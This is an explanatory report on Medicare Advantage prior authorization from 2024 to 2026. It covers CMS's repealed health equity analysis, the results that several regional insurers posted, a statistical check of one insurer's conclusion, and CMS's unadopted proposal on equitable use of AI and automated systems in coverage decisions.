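# Medicare Advantage rules on health equity review of prior authorization and on AI, 2024 to 2026

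## What is prior authorization in Medicare Advantage, and what rules governed it before April 2024?

Medicare is the US public health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. In Medicare Advantage (MA), private insurers cover enrollees for a fixed monthly payment per person. About 34 million people, more than half of all beneficiaries, had MA coverage in 2025, according to American Action Forum's *Primer Medicare Advantage the Annual Rulemaking Cycle*. The rest use traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, also regulates the private plans.

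Prior authorization is a plan's requirement that it approve an item or service before the patient receives it. It is one form of utilization management (UM), the methods a plan uses to control which services it pays for. Between 2024 and 2026, CMS adopted and then repealed a requirement that plans compare prior authorization results for disadvantaged enrollees with those for other enrollees, and it proposed but never adopted a rule on equitable use of artificial intelligence (AI). Both built on regulations CMS issued in April 2023.

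### How plans are paid

The monthly payment starts from a bid. Each year a plan tells CMS what it would charge to provide the standard Medicare hospital and medical benefits to an average enrollee. CMS sets the bid against a benchmark, which KFF's *How Medicare Pays Medicare Advantage Plans* defines as the most the government will pay for an average enrollee in a given county. (KFF is a health policy research organization.) The arithmetic is in MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage program payment system* (2024), from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare:

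payment = base rate × risk score + rebate

A plan that bids below the benchmark receives its bid as the base rate, plus a rebate of 50, 65 or 70 percent of the difference, depending on its quality rating. If it bids above the benchmark, the benchmark becomes the base rate and enrollees pay the excess as a premium. The risk score raises or lowers the payment according to the enrollee's age, sex, diagnoses, disability and Medicaid status. For example, a plan that bids $1,000 a month against a $1,200 benchmark, with a 65 percent rebate, would get $1,000 plus a $130 rebate for a person of average risk. MedPAC (2026) expects payments to average $16,242 per person in 2026, including $2,660 in rebates, which plans use for extra benefits.

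The formula doesn't depend on how much care the enrollee uses that month, so a plan that pays for a hospital stay receives no more that month than a plan that refuses it. MedPAC describes this as an incentive to cut unnecessary services and encourage preventive care. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a 2022 report from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), describes a potential incentive to deny people access to services. Both descriptions are right, because declining a service saves the plan the same amount whether the service was wasteful or needed.

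There is real waste for prior authorization to cut. Graham and Schmidt (2025), in *Prior Authorization in Medicare Advantage*, cite one study in which up to 40 percent of Medicare beneficiaries received some low-value care in a year, and another in which MA plans provided significantly less of it than traditional Medicare did. But the government has not saved money as a result. They also cite a MedPAC estimate that in 2025 Medicare would pay 20 percent, or about $84 billion, more for MA enrollees than for similar people in traditional Medicare.

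### From request to appeal

A doctor or hospital usually submits the request. The plan's clinical staff then check whether the care is medically necessary for this patient and whether Medicare's coverage rules allow it. When Graham and Schmidt described the process in March 2025, a plan had up to 14 days to answer a standard request and 72 hours to answer an expedited one. Expedited requests are for patients whose health could suffer from the longer wait. The standard limit fell to 7 calendar days in January 2026.

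The plan can approve the request in full, approve part of it (for example, 10 therapy sessions when the doctor asked for 14) or deny it. After a denial, the enrollee can appeal to the plan itself, which CMS calls reconsideration. If the plan upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and an enrollee who loses there can appeal further.

The best source on the scale of prior authorization in MA is KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), which uses data that insurers must report to CMS. About 99 percent of MA enrollees are in plans that require prior authorization for at least some services, most often expensive ones such as hospital and nursing facility stays and chemotherapy.

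| Prior authorization in MA, 2024 | |
|---|---|
| Decisions | 52.8 million |
| Approved in full | 48.7 million |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million (7.7%) |
| Share of denials appealed | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals at least partly successful | 80.7% |

These percentages imply roughly 470,000 appeals, about 380,000 of them successful, and more than 3.6 million uncontested denials. The high success rate suggests that many requests deserved approval the first time, although KFF notes that some may have initially lacked the right paperwork. The 80.7 percent rate can't be assumed to hold for the uncontested denials, since people presumably appeal the cases they expect to win.

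A plan's denial rate alone is a poor measure of how heavy its prior authorization requirements are. UnitedHealth Group denied 12.8 percent of requests and Elevance Health denied 4.2 percent, but Elevance handled three requests per enrollee, compared with one at UnitedHealth. Traditional Medicare denied 22.9 percent but handled only about 2 requests per 100 beneficiaries, for a short list of services that includes several with a history of overuse.

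KFF could not break the MA figures down by type of service, because insurers report one total for each contract with CMS, and a contract usually covers several plans. Graham and Schmidt note that the data also don't describe the people whose care the plans denied. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether poor or disabled enrollees faced more denials than others. CMS's health equity analysis of April 2024 was supposed to provide that comparison.

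### Does the burden fall unevenly?

Public data do allow an indirect test. *Prior Authorization Requirements in Medicare Advantage and County Social Vulnerability* (2026), published in *The American Journal of Managed Care*, compared 2,945 US counties using 2022 data. The study recorded which of 34 categories of Medicare-covered services required prior authorization in each MA plan, giving more weight to categories on which traditional Medicare spends more. It averaged the results across the plans in each county, weighted by enrollment, and sorted the counties into tenths on the Social Vulnerability Index, a federal measure that covers income, education, housing and other conditions.

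On this weighted measure, plans required prior authorization for 86.3 percent of services in the least socioeconomically vulnerable tenth of counties and 93.5 percent in the most vulnerable tenth, a gap of 7.2 percentage points. The gap was widest for psychiatric services, at 16.9 points (75.4 against 92.3 percent). It was only about 5 points for acute hospital care and for drugs that clinicians administer, where most plans everywhere already require approval. The most vulnerable counties had about as many plans as the least vulnerable, but about five fewer of the lenient ones and three or four more of the strictest. Smaller insurers seem to account for the pattern. UnitedHealthcare, the largest insurer, required authorization for 99 percent of services in both rich and poor counties.

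This study's data show only whether a plan requires prior authorization somewhere within a broad category, not how often the plan applied the requirement or what it decided. The data also describe counties rather than individuals, so a poor enrollee in a rich county counts toward that county's average. The study excluded special needs plans, including those for people who have both Medicare and Medicaid, which removes many of the low-income enrollees CMS was most concerned about in 2024. Sorting counties by racial and ethnic makeup, or by housing and transportation, showed no consistent pattern.

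Monthly premiums averaged $29 in the least vulnerable counties and $8 in the most vulnerable, so some enrollees may be accepting more prior authorization in exchange for a cheaper plan. The study makes it likely that people in poorer counties face more paperwork, and perhaps more waiting, but it cannot show whether they are refused care more often. It appeared in August 2026, too late to influence any of the CMS decisions discussed here.

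### The yearly rule, and why a "2025" rule dates from 2024

CMS revises the MA regulations roughly once a year. It publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule adopting, changing or declining each proposal. When CMS finalizes a proposal, it adopts it as binding law. The final rule has a preamble, where CMS answers the comments and explains its reasoning, followed by the text that enters the Code of Federal Regulations. Each rule is named after the contract year, the calendar year of coverage it mainly applies to. Plans submit bids in early June for the following year, so CMS usually tries to settle the rules in the spring.

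CMS proposed the contract year 2024 rule in December 2022, received nearly a thousand letters in response, issued the final version on April 5, 2023, and applied most of it to coverage from January 1, 2024. The contract year 2025 rule followed in April 2024. CMS can also defer part of a proposal, as it did when it left some of the December 2022 proposals for a later rule.

### What CMS required in April 2023

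The immediate background was the inspector general's 2022 report, in which physicians and coding experts reviewed case files and found that 13 percent of the prior authorization requests that plans denied met traditional Medicare's coverage rules. Some commenters objected that the sample included only 250 denials from a short period. CMS replied in the preamble to *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2024 Policy and Technical Changes* (2023) that a separate study had traced 15 percent of denials to criteria that plans had added, and that clearer rules were worthwhile even if only a few insurers were at fault.

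The central change concerned coverage criteria, the conditions a patient must meet before Medicare pays. Plans must follow traditional Medicare's statutes and regulations, its national coverage determinations, and the local determinations that apply in their area. They may write criteria of their own only where Medicare's are not "fully established": where a general provision needs more detail before reviewers can apply it consistently, where a determination expressly leaves room for other cases, or where Medicare has no criteria at all. Even then the plan must base its criteria on widely used treatment guidelines or strong clinical literature, and must publish them along with the evidence. Insurers complained that this would stop them from steering patients toward equally good, cheaper treatments. CMS replied that they could still offer such alternatives, but could not refuse the covered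 service because the patient had not tried something else first, unless Medicare's own rules or the published evidence called for that order. (Certain drugs kept a separate exception.)

The second change, which matters most for AI, is that a plan must decide medical necessity from the individual's own circumstances, including medical history, the physician's recommendations and clinical notes (42 CFR 422.101(c)). If the plan expects to deny a request on medical grounds, even in part, a physician or other health professional with expertise in the relevant field must review the case first. CMS also limited prior authorization to confirming diagnoses or other medical criteria and checking that care is necessary. Once a plan has approved a service, it cannot later refuse to pay for it as unnecessary, except for good cause or fraud.

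To keep plans' policies in line with these rules, CMS created the UM committee in a new section, 42 CFR 422.137. The plan's medical director leads it. Most members must be practicing physicians, including at least one who is independent of the insurer and free of conflicts of interest, and at least one who is an expert in the care of elderly or disabled people. Members must also come from various clinical specialties. From January 1, 2024, a plan could use only UM policies that the committee had approved. The committee must review every policy at least once a year against Medicare's coverage rules and current clinical guidelines, drop requirements for services that no longer warrant them, and record its reasons in writing for CMS to inspect on request.

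The committee reviewed policies and had no duty to examine their results. One commenter asked CMS to require the committee to examine the number of approvals and denials under each policy, along with a sample of denied cases. Others wanted it to publish its minutes. CMS adopted neither suggestion but said it would consider both in future rules. The committee also had no seat for someone with expertise in health equity until CMS added one in April 2024.

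### The February 2024 memo on algorithms and AI

Plans and their contractors increasingly use proprietary models to predict how much post-acute care a patient will need, meaning care after a hospital stay in a nursing facility, a rehabilitation facility or at home. Insurers say the models only assist clinicians. Graham and Schmidt report that patient advocates contend the models have in effect made the decisions, and enrollees have brought class actions over denials of this kind. CMS addressed this only briefly in the 2023 preamble, telling plans not to rely on software that ignores an individual's circumstances.

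CMS went further in a memo to all MA insurers dated February 6, 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024). It said that the new rules did not bar plans from using algorithms or AI to assist in coverage decisions, but that the insurer remains responsible for making sure each decision follows all the rules that apply. An algorithm that decides coverage using a larger data set instead of the patient's own history and the doctor's recommendations and notes breaks the rule on medical necessity.

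CMS gave the example of a patient in post-acute care. The plan may consider a software prediction of how long the patient is likely to stay, but it may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. Someone must reassess the patient before the plan issues a termination notice, and the patient must no longer need that level of care when coverage stops. If the patient appeals, the plan bears the burden of proof. A plan also cannot use AI alone to deny a hospital admission or downgrade it to an observation stay.

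CMS also said that plans may not use AI to shift their published criteria over time, because those criteria are fixed, and that predictive tools may not apply criteria the plan has not made public. This is a strict reading, and probably hard to follow when a model's developers cannot say exactly what drives its output.

The memo explained how CMS interpreted an existing regulation and did not create a new one. CMS planned to enforce that regulation in 2024 by auditing insurers that served about 88 percent of MA enrollees, with physicians re-examining denied requests. Members of both houses of Congress later wrote to CMS that the guidance did not go far enough.

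In the memo, CMS expressed concern that algorithms and AI "can exacerbate discrimination and bias" and reminded insurers of Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in certain health programs. CMS said that before using a tool, insurers should make sure it does not perpetuate existing bias or introduce new bias. It did not prescribe a test for bias or ask insurers to report what they found.

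## What did the April 2024 rule require, and what did the plans' first reports show?

On April 4, 2024, two months after the memo, CMS issued the contract year 2025 rule, which required plans to start measuring unequal results. CMS (2024) wrote in its fact sheet that prior authorization may burden underserved groups more than others and may delay or deny them services. The rule therefore required each plan's UM committee to include someone with expertise in health equity, broadly the aim that everyone has a fair chance of good health. The committee also had to conduct a yearly health equity analysis of prior authorization, and the plan had to publish the results.

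### The new member and the analysis

Plans had to fill the new seat from January 1, 2025. To give them some flexibility, CMS gave examples of expertise instead of defining it. The California Hospital Association's *HPA Summary of MA and Part D Contract Year 2025 final rule* (2024) lists them: a degree or credential with an emphasis on health equity, experience with studies that identify disparities, or experience leading organization-wide equity policies or advocacy. None of these is a medical qualification, so a researcher or a policy director could take the seat.

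The whole committee was responsible for the analysis, but the health equity member had to approve it before the plan posted it, and had no other special power. CMS set no threshold above which a gap would require a plan to change a policy or explain itself. If the results worried the health equity member, that member could only try to persuade the rest of the committee.

Each analysis covered a single plan, which gave more detail than the contract-wide totals CMS already collected. It used data from the previous contract year, so the first reports, due by July 1, 2025, described decisions that plans made in 2024, before the new committee members had to be in place.

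### Who was compared with whom

The analysis compared enrollees who had at least one social risk factor with enrollees who had none. CMS recognized two:

- receiving the low-income subsidy, which helps with Medicare drug costs, or being dually eligible for Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes
- having a disability

Plans identified disability with a code in federal records that gives the original reason a person qualified for Medicare. The code misses people who joined Medicare at 65 and became disabled later. Unless they also have a low income, they are counted in the comparison group, and this probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

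CMS took both factors from the Health Equity Index, a reward it created in April 2023 for the 2027 star ratings, which score plans on quality. Louisiana Blue's *2024 Annual Health Equity Analysis* gives the same explanation for the choice of factors, and adds that CMS wanted the analysis done plan by plan because data on enrollees' risk factors are available at the plan level.

Race and ethnicity were not among the factors. NCQA, an organization that accredits health plans, had objected to the same omission when CMS first proposed the index, warning that it could mask existing inequities or make them worse. The objection also applies to the 2024 analysis, because a plan could deny Black enrollees more often than white enrollees with similar incomes and the required figures would not reveal it. But many plans would have struggled to compare denial rates by race. The Health Plan, an insurer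 in West Virginia, reported in its *2024 Health Equity Analysis on Prior Authorizations* that about 47 percent of the members studied had left the question on race and ethnicity blank or declined to answer it. In its plan for dually eligible people, the figure was 64 percent.

### The eight metrics

For each of the two groups, the plan had to report:

1. the percentage of standard requests it approved
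2. the percentage of standard requests it denied
3. the percentage of standard requests it approved after appeal
4. the percentage of requests for which it extended the review period and then approved the request
5. the percentage of expedited requests it approved
6. the percentage of expedited requests it denied
7. the average and median time it took to decide standard requests
8. the average and median time it took to decide expedited requests

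Each measure was a single figure for all items and services combined, excluding drugs. Plans did not have to report how many requests each percentage was based on.

The rules for posting the analysis were stricter. According to the American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2024), plans had to display it prominently, link to it from their website's footer, and let visitors read it for free without entering a password or providing any information. The analysis also had to be machine-readable and searchable, with a .txt file to help researchers and other third parties access it.

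The requirement did not mention AI. Plans did not have to disclose whether software had helped decide a request, so a biased tool could show up only through its effect on the eight metrics, which also reflected everything else that affected them. The tool's effect could easily be too small to notice. Suppose a plan used a model only for nursing facility stays, which made up 5 percent of each group's requests. If the model raised the denial rate on those requests by 10 percentage points for disadvantaged enrollees, their overall denial rate would rise by only half a percentage point.

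### What commenters wanted

Some commenters argued that denial rates don't necessarily follow social risk factors, so publishing them this way could mislead enrollees. CMS answered that the analysis was a first step toward understanding how plans use prior authorization and its effects. That does not really answer the objection, which still applies when interpreting an actual gap in denial rates.

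Others worried about whether the public could use the reports and suggested an executive summary for each. CMS thought a short set of totals would not overwhelm anyone. One commenter wanted plans to explain why they deny services that meet Medicare's coverage rules. APTA wanted separate figures for physical, occupational and speech therapy, which it said are often tied to disability and very often need prior authorization. CMS kept the single totals in 2024 but asked for views on more detail, and that November it proposed reporting by item and service.

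CMS partly addressed concerns about the burden on plans by excluding drugs from the health equity analysis. A separate 2024 rule already required plans to publish nearly the same metrics, also without drugs, for all their enrollees, and CMS wanted plans to be able to calculate one set of metrics for two populations.

CMS had also asked whether plans should send it a link to their reports. Many commenters said yes, and some wanted the link to replace public posting. CMS kept public posting and did not require the link, so anyone who wanted a national picture had to search insurers' websites one at a time. When KFF collected the similar all-enrollee figures for *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), it could not find some of the reports, even from the largest MA insurers.

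Several commenters asked what CMS would do with the results, and some suggested counting them toward the Health Equity Index. CMS replied that for now it wanted the analysis for information and would consider it when making future policy. CMS was looking for disparities within each plan and, as the California Hospital Association summary notes, was not requiring comparisons between plans.

### What plans posted

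CMS stopped enforcing the requirement before the first deadline and later repealed it. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS Suspends New Medicare Advantage Prior Authorization Transparency Rules Amid Public Concerns* describes the decision to stop enforcement. Some insurers posted reports anyway, and several had finished theirs by May 2025. The eight reports discussed here are not a representative sample, because they come from a handful of regional insurers and include none from the biggest national companies.

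Five reports give denial rates that allow at least a rough comparison. Besides Louisiana Blue's, they are CDPHP's *Annual Health Equity Analysis*, from New York; SummaCare's *2024 Medicare Health Equity Authorization metrics* (2025), from Ohio; WellSense's *Health Equity- Prior Authorization Analysis* (2025), which covers plans in New England; and Blue Shield of California's *Medicare health equity analysis report*.

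| Standard requests denied, 2024 | With social risk factors | Without | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana Blue | 1.32% | 1.19% | +0.13 |
| CDPHP | 12.8% | 10.3% | +2.5 |
| SummaCare | 7.69% | 7.53% | +0.16 |
| WellSense (New Hampshire) | 1.93% | 2.04% | −0.11 |
| Blue Shield of California | 1% | 3% | −2 |

Blue Shield of California reported enrollees with financial assistance and enrollees with disabilities separately, and the rate was 1 percent for both.

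Denial rates vary much more between insurers than between the two groups within any one insurer. (KFF put the national denial rate for all requests at 7.7 percent.) Some of the variation between insurers may come from how they counted. SummaCare, for example, counted partial approvals as denials and left out withdrawn requests.

Louisiana Blue and SummaCare did not publish how many requests they handled, which makes the small gaps hard to interpret. Louisiana Blue's gap would be statistically significant (unlikely to arise by chance) only if the insurer had handled roughly 56,000 standard requests from each group.

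WellSense did publish its counts. In New Hampshire it denied 9 of 466 standard requests from enrollees with risk factors and 2 of 98 from the others, so one more denial in the smaller group would have raised its rate from 2 to 3 percent. In its Senior Care Options plan every enrollee had a risk factor, so there was no comparison group, and WellSense reported only that it had denied 70 of 2,118 standard requests. Any plan restricted to dually eligible people would also lack a comparison group, even though the rule was designed with those people in mind.

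WellSense's report also has the best example of a comparison that led a plan to check its data. Expedited requests from enrollees with risk factors took 1.57 days on average, compared with 1.00 for other enrollees. Staff reviewed the individual cases and found one hospital request recorded as taking 42 days because the figure included the patient's whole stay in a nursing facility. WellSense had approved the request in 59 minutes. Without that case, the average was 0.71 days.

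Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas' *Impact of Prior Authorization on Medicare Advantage Enrollees with Social Risk Factors* gives the result of a statistical test but, in its text, no denial rates. The insurer used a chi-squared test, which compares the number of cases in each category with the number expected if outcomes were unrelated to risk factors. The result was 5.95 with 6 degrees of freedom, below the 12.592 needed for significance. The p value was .43, so chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 43 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of equal treatment because the insurer had very few denials (it mentions fewer than five). It ran a second test meant for small numbers, but neither test was likely to detect a difference. The data also came from the contractor that handles prior authorization for hospital admissions, although the rule covered all items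 and services.

Two other insurers compared the wrong groups. Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Rhode Island's *2024 Health Equity Report* shows denial rates of 4.88 percent for enrollees with risk factors and 4.61 percent "overall." The overall figure seems to include enrollees with risk factors, which would understate the gap. The Health Plan compared its dual-eligible plan (1.26 percent denied) with its ordinary HMO (1.39 percent), so it counted HMO members with disabilities or the low-income subsidy as having no risk factors.

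The Health Plan also seems to have tested for a gap in only one direction. Of the requests whose review it extended, it approved 83 percent in the dual-eligible plan and 67 percent in the HMO, and it denied the rest. Because every request was either approved or denied, a two-sided test would give the same p value for both outcomes. The insurer reported .2965 for approvals and .7035 for denials, which add up to 1, as they would in a test that looks only for higher rates in the dual-eligible plan. That is the wrong direction for approvals, because the concern is that disadvantaged people get fewer of them. The insurer approved 61.5 percent of expedited requests in the dual-eligible plan and 90.9 percent in the HMO, and reported a p value of .9665. Testing for a lower rate in the dual-eligible plan would give about .03, so the insurer's finding of no significant difference in expedited approvals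 is not reliable. The number of requests was probably tiny, though, and it's unclear what happened to those that weren't approved, because neither plan recorded any expedited denials.

### Checking CDPHP's conclusion

CDPHP had the largest gap against enrollees with risk factors. It called the gap slight and reported no statistically significant differences. It also reported 8,066 authorizations for enrollees with risk factors and 14,175 for those without, so readers can check its claim about statistical significance.

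The usual check is a two-proportion test. It divides the gap between two rates by the amount that such a gap would typically vary by chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' denial rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of requests, and p is the combined denial rate, about 0.112. The difference in rates is 0.128 − 0.103 = 0.025 and the denominator is 0.0044, so z is about 5.7. A z above 1.96 is significant by the usual standard. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in ten million times.

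The different number of authorizations in each group doesn't help explain the gap, although CDPHP suggested that it did. Percentages already account for group size, and chance has little effect on them with this many requests. If CDPHP had denied both groups at the lower rate, enrollees with risk factors would have had about 200 fewer denials.

One of the calculation's two assumptions is that the totals count only standard requests. They may also include expedited ones, for which the gap was smaller (11.3 against 10.4 percent). If only half the requests were standard, z would still be about 4. It would fall below 1.96 only if fewer than about one in eight were standard.

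The other assumption is that each request is independent. One person may make several requests, and a plan may well decide them alike, so 8,066 requests provide less information than requests from 8,066 separate people would. This clustering would have to raise the variance about eightfold to make the result statistically insignificant. If every enrollee had made three requests and CDPHP had always decided all three the same way, the variance would only triple. CDPHP's conclusion is therefore very probably wrong statistically, though it did publish the numbers needed to check it.

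### What a gap can and cannot show

A significant gap still does not show that CDPHP treated anyone unfairly. The commenters who called the data potentially misleading had a point, because the two groups may request different services. A hypothetical plan might deny 20 percent of therapy requests and 5 percent of all others, regardless of who makes them. If therapy made up 52 percent of requests from enrollees with risk factors and 35 percent from everyone else, the plan would deny 12.8 percent of the first group's requests and about 10.3 percent of the second's. These rates match CDPHP's, even though the hypothetical plan treats both groups identically. The therapy figures are invented, and CDPHP's report does not show whether its actual mix of services was similar.

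Combining results across services can also hide unfair treatment. A plan might deny poor enrollees more often for each service and still report the same overall denial rate for them as for other enrollees, if poor enrollees mostly request services that the plan rarely denies.

Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) reject equal approval rates as a test of fairness for automated prior authorization, because legitimate medical criteria often differ between demographic groups. They propose comparing error rates instead. They checked whether a model's accuracy was within 5 percentage points across groups defined by sex, age, race or ethnicity, and socioeconomic status, using 7,166 human-reviewed cases under 27 medical guidelines. They work for Anterior, which sells AI for prior authorization, so they have an interest in which test regulators prefer.

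Their argument has merit because an error rate separates wrongful denials from justified ones, which none of the eight metrics does. But someone has to review the cases to establish the right answer, and if the reviewers share the model's bias, the comparison will miss it. A five-point margin is also generous, since CDPHP's gap was half that size and amounted to about 200 denials. CMS's approach takes less work, but it is better suited to flagging plans whose case files someone should review than to determining whether a plan is fair.

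### The same metric, calculated differently

Two of the eight metrics did not work even for flagging plans, because insurers used different denominators. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for enrollees with risk factors and the second is for the comparison group.

| | Extended, then approved | Approved after appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana Blue | 0.03% / 0.02% | 0.03% / 0.16% |
| SummaCare | 96.36% / 100% | 0.19% / 0.13% |
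| CDPHP | 100% / 100% | 0.5% / 0.5% |
| WellSense (New Hampshire) | no extensions | 88.24% / 100% |
| Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Rhode Island | no extensions | 24.49% / 22.68% |

CMS's wording for the first of these metrics allows two calculations. Suppose a plan receives 10,000 requests, extends the review of three and approves all three. The result is 0.03 percent if the plan divides by all requests, or 100 percent if it divides by extended requests. Louisiana Blue evidently divided by all requests, while SummaCare and CDPHP divided by extended requests. A percentage of all requests is also hard to interpret within a single plan, because a higher figure could mean that the plan delayed more people or that it approved more of those it delayed.

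The denominators for the appeal figures are also unclear. Figures below 1 percent make sense as shares of all standard requests, while WellSense's make sense as shares of appeals. WellSense listed 17 appeals from New Hampshire enrollees with risk factors but only 11 denials for that group, counting both standard and expedited requests, so the appeals presumably came from a wider set of cases. Rhode Island's figures could be shares of denials or of appeals, and the report gives no way to tell.

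The figures that plans now publish for all enrollees have similar problems. KFF left the extension metric out of its 2026 analysis because some insurers reported it only for standard requests and others reported standard and expedited requests separately. CMS has since proposed to fix the denominators for those figures and to make insurers publish the number of requests. The proposal would make plans easier to compare, but it would not separate enrollees with social risk factors from the rest.

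## What did CMS propose in November 2024 for AI and for the health equity analysis?

CMS released its proposed rule for contract year 2026 on November 26, 2024, according to the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2024), and published it in the Federal Register on December 10. One proposal would have required plans to preserve equitable access to care when they use AI or other automated systems. Another would have required them to report the eight prior authorization metrics separately for each item and service. CMS made both proposals more than seven months before the first health equity analyses were due, so it had no results from those analyses to draw on. In April 2025, it declined to finalize either proposal.

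### The wording of the AI proposal

CMS proposed adding a paragraph to 42 CFR 422.112(a)(8). That regulation already required plans to provide services in a culturally competent manner and to promote equitable access for all enrollees. It lists examples of these enrollees, including people who live in rural or deprived areas or suffer from persistent poverty.

In the preamble, CMS (2024) described two new requirements. Plans would have to provide services equitably "irrespective of delivery method or origin, whether from human or automated systems." Any AI or automated system "must be used in a manner that preserves equitable access to MA services." CMS did not extend the proposal to Medicare's drug plans because, it said, its review of their drug lists already checks for discrimination.

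CMS did not define equitable access in its discussion of AI. Elsewhere in the proposal, it defined health equity as everyone having "a fair and just opportunity to attain their optimal health," regardless of race, disability, socioeconomic status, geography and other factors. That is a goal for a whole health system, and a plan can't use it to determine whether a particular model is acceptable. A plan could take equitable access to mean equal approval rates, equal error rates or just the absence of deliberate discrimination.

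### What counted as AI or an automated system

CMS took its definition of AI from a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set.

CMS based the broader term, "automated system", on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in October 2022. The term covers any system, software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform policy, collect data or otherwise interact with people. This could include a spreadsheet that adds up a risk score as well as a machine learning model.

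CMS's proposed definition excluded "passive computing infrastructure," such as web hosting, networking, data storage and cybersecurity, as long as the technology does not influence decisions. The definition covered only systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access.

The preamble included a third term, "patient care decision support tool," from the civil rights regulations (45 CFR 92.4). The term covers any tool, automated or not, that a plan uses to support clinical decisions, including paper flowcharts and clinical guidelines. CMS said it would adopt this definition, but its proposed amendments to the MA definitions (42 CFR 422.2) added only "automated system." The omission was probably a harmless oversight, because the new requirement did not depend on the third term.

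Humana (2025), which insured about 6.2 million MA enrollees, objected that the word "process" in the definition could cover manual work. It asked CMS to limit the definition to systems or software "with embedded algorithms." The concern seems overstated, since the definition already required the process to use computation.

### The evidence CMS cited

CMS's main example of algorithmic discrimination came from medical scheduling. Some providers use AI to predict which patients will miss an appointment and double-book those patients' slots. Lower-income patients miss more appointments because of problems with transportation, childcare and work schedules. The model therefore flags them more often, so they wait longer when they do come and miss still more appointments.

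CMS also cited a 2023 study by Emily Getzen and colleagues in the *Journal of Biomedical Informatics*. It found that people of color and people of lower socioeconomic status typically have less complete electronic health records, which can affect how well AI detects disease or predicts risk for them. For more general arguments about biased algorithms, CMS cited a 2016 White House report and a 2020 law review article.

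None of these examples involves an insurer deciding whether to cover care. On MA itself, CMS cited only concerns raised by outsiders about possible harm to beneficiaries. The finding on incomplete records is the most relevant to prior authorization, because a model may find less evidence of medical need in a sparse record. But CMS had no study showing that this had happened in an MA plan.

### Vendors, testing and enforcement

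The proposal would have made a plan responsible for the results of any AI tool that it licensed or that its contractor used. CMS based this on an existing regulation, 42 CFR 422.504(i)(1), under which an insurer remains responsible for work it delegates. A plan could not have excused a biased decision by saying that the vendor kept the model's design secret.

The proposal did not require plans to test their tools for bias, disclose them to enrollees or CMS, or commission an audit. CMS instead gave three examples of how a plan could comply:

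- understand and limit the effect of biased data that goes into a system
- regularly review each system to make sure its use is not discriminatory
- avoid using outputs with a known bias, such as expected utilization, in a way that discriminates

CMS would have enforced the requirement through its usual audits and penalties. It expected no new burden on plans because it considered the proposal a clarification of existing policy. But the law firm Sidley's *CMS Proposes Artificial Intelligence Limits and Utilization Management Guardrails for Medicare Advantage* describes the guardrails as new and as the first that CMS had proposed for plans' use of AI. The estimate of no new burden supports CMS's narrower reading, since a plan that had to test every tool would have had to pay for the tests.

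Humana supported the goal but feared that plans might read the wording more broadly than CMS intended, which could burden them unduly. It also complained that CMS had not made clear how it would measure compliance, and that a plan might be unable to prove it had complied. This complaint was fair, because without a definition of equity or a required test, neither a plan nor an auditor could have known which results counted as a violation.

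### What the proposal would have added to existing law

Two sets of anti-discrimination rules already applied to plans that used AI.

| | Whom it protects | What the plan must do |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1852(b) of the Social Security Act and 42 CFR 422.110(a) | People in poor health or with disabilities | Not deny, limit or put conditions on coverage because of a factor related to health status |
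| Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and 45 CFR 92.210 | People of any race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability status | Not discriminate through decision support tools, and make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk |
| AI guardrail proposal | All enrollees, with poor and rural people among the examples | Use AI and automated systems in a way that preserves equitable access |

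The Section 1557 regulation, which the health department issued in May 2024, is more specific than the CMS proposal. It requires organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These requirements took effect in May 2025. CMS borrowed the regulation's definition of a decision support tool but did not discuss these requirements in its AI proposal.

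Neither set of rules directly protects people from worse treatment because they are poor or live in a rural area. The CMS proposal would have covered them, but the existing text of 42 CFR 422.112(a)(8) already did. CMS argued that plans already had to provide equitable access whatever tools they used. The proposal would mainly have made this explicit, so a plan could not argue that a paragraph about culturally competent services did not apply to its coverage software.

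The overlap supports the objection that the proposal duplicated existing law. But the proposal would have let CMS auditors cite a specific sentence on automated systems instead of inferring the duty from a general one. That advantage is small if the sentence doesn't define equitable access.

### How it would have applied to a nursing care prediction

Suppose a plan licenses a model that predicts how many days a patient will need in a nursing facility after a hip fracture. The model uses the patient's home address as an input, and it was trained on records in which people from poor neighborhoods often left early because they could not afford the daily copayments. For two patients with the same injury and needs, it predicts 18 days for the one from a wealthy neighborhood and 14 for the one from a poor neighborhood.

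The model is an automated system under the proposed definition, because it uses computation to aid a decision that affects access to care. The plan is responsible for it even though a vendor built it. Under CMS's February 2024 memo, the plan cannot end coverage on day 14 based on the prediction alone. Someone must first reassess the patient. But the plan might use the prediction to schedule that reassessment. The poorer patient would then face a review, and perhaps an appeal, four days earlier, even if the reviewer judged each case correctly.

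Section 1852(b) probably doesn't prohibit this, because living in a poor neighborhood is not a health status factor. Section 1557 might prohibit it if the neighborhood effect amounted to racial discrimination, but that would be harder to prove. The model presumably also uses age and disability, so the plan would have to make reasonable efforts to reduce bias related to those, but not bias related to income.

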